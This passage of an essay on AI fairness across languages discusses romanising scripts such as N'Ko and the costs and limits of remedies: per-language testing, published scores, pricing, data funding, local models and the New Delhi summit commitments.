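Romanisation can improve a model's performance in some languages and reduce the number of tokens. But if speakers have to romanise the text themselves, they take on extra work and sometimes other burdens.

Solomana Kanté, a Guinean writer, created the N'Ko script in 1949 for the Manding languages of West Africa, which people had previously written in Arabic or Latin letters. Its supporters teach it and publish in it because they value having a script made for their own languages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, N'Ko text has a token premium of almost nine. Telling N'Ko users to save money by typing in Latin letters would mean asking them to give up the script Kanté made for their languages. N'Ko also marks tone, so a converter that drops tone marks would remove information.

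Changing how people write can do harm even when the letters stay the same. Bird found that a new spelling standard undermined the confidence of speakers of Kunwinjku, an Aboriginal language. They now knew there was a correct way to write and that they hadn't learned it, so many welcomed a language activity that involved no writing.

It is unfair to make people switch scripts to get a decent price or a good answer, but developers can still use romanisation inside the system. A developer could convert N'Ko to Latin letters before the model reads it and convert the answer back, so that users never see the Latin text. The developer would then pay for the conversion and be responsible for any errors in it. Many Hindi speakers also choose to type in Latin letters, so handling romanised Hindi well helps them.

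The other three standards could all approve of compulsory romanisation if it raised scores or lowered prices. Only community control requires the speakers' agreement.

### What each remedy would cost

Testing every supported language before release would be the most direct protection against unnoticed losses. A fairly small test can detect a large loss. With about 380 questions, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and independent answers from the two versions of the model. Detecting a fall from 60% to 58% takes about 9,500 questions. Testing both versions on the same questions usually reduces these numbers, but the developer needs a separate test for each kind of task.

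Writing good test questions is harder. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. Translated tests can also miss what matters locally. A health test written for a Western country may barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on Samiksha, an Indian test suite, with community health workers who knew what terms people use and how long they want answers to be. This collaboration improves a test but makes it slower and more expensive to produce.

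Developers could also publish how much of a model's earlier above-chance performance remains in each language. Publishing these figures takes little work once the tests exist, but it could encourage companies to train for the published tests and neglect everything else. Bhatia and colleagues also want independent testing, and object that companies offering access to researchers can choose their own evaluators. Choudhury and Deshpande suggest additional rankings based on principles other than the average, which would make it harder to hide a bad result in one language.

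Pricing by content would shift costs between customers. Suppose 2% of a provider's exchanges are in Amharic and each takes 6.76 times as much computing as an exchange in English, while all the others cost the same as English. Charging the same price for every exchange would raise the price for English speakers by 11.5%. A better tokeniser that cut the Amharic multiple to 2.27 would reduce that increase to 2.5%. A provider that couldn't pass on the extra cost would lose money on every Amharic exchange and might stop supporting the language. Câmara suggests charging for a licence, for installed capacity or for each completed task instead of for usage, but adds that charging by task works only if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

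Funding data would do more for languages that models have never handled well. Blasi and colleagues point to projects in which language experts work together to build small, carefully checked datasets at fairly low cost. These have worked well for grammatical analysis, but translation and speech systems need far more data and computing power. Funding datasets also doesn't settle who controls them. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) published after India's AI summit argues that inclusion depends on who produces and digitises a language and who takes part in creating the data. It calls for investment in the communities and institutions that make good datasets possible.

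Locally built models could give speakers more control, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that companies consider smaller models for groups of related languages. Câmara doubts that many so-called national models are local. Most start from a foreign model and inherit its tokeniser, its licence and much of its knowledge. Building from scratch avoids this but costs much more, and it can exclude languages in new ways. For example, the Brazilian model Tucano has a vocabulary that turns up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts into "unknown" tokens. A national model may also serve a country's main language and neglect its smaller ones, so government control doesn't necessarily give every language community control.

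Per-language testing and access to older versions of the model offer the most protection against forgetting for their cost. Neither would help speakers whose language the model never learned, nor would a budget spent only on preventing losses.

### What governments and companies have promised

India has made one of the larger public investments in this area. Its Press Information Bureau reported in February 2026 that a subsidised national facility had more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train models, and that a public platform called AIKosh offered more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models. The government also chose 12 start-ups from over 500 proposals to build models trained on Indian data and languages. These programmes make it easier to build models for under-served languages without giving speakers a right to them.

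The most relevant international promise came that month from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in its series held in the Global South. According to Telecom Live, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Indian firms such as Sarvam and BharatGen.

One of the two commitments concerns evaluation in different languages and cultures. Bhatia and colleagues call it a clear but nonbinding requirement for companies to run multilingual evaluations, and a "massive step forward". The wording in Global Government Forum's report on the summit (2026) is looser. Participants are to collaborate on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, with "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

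That wording sets no minimum score and doesn't require a company to test any particular language, publish the results or delay an update that makes the model worse in a language. A company could release the update in the invented example without testing the smaller language and still keep its promise.
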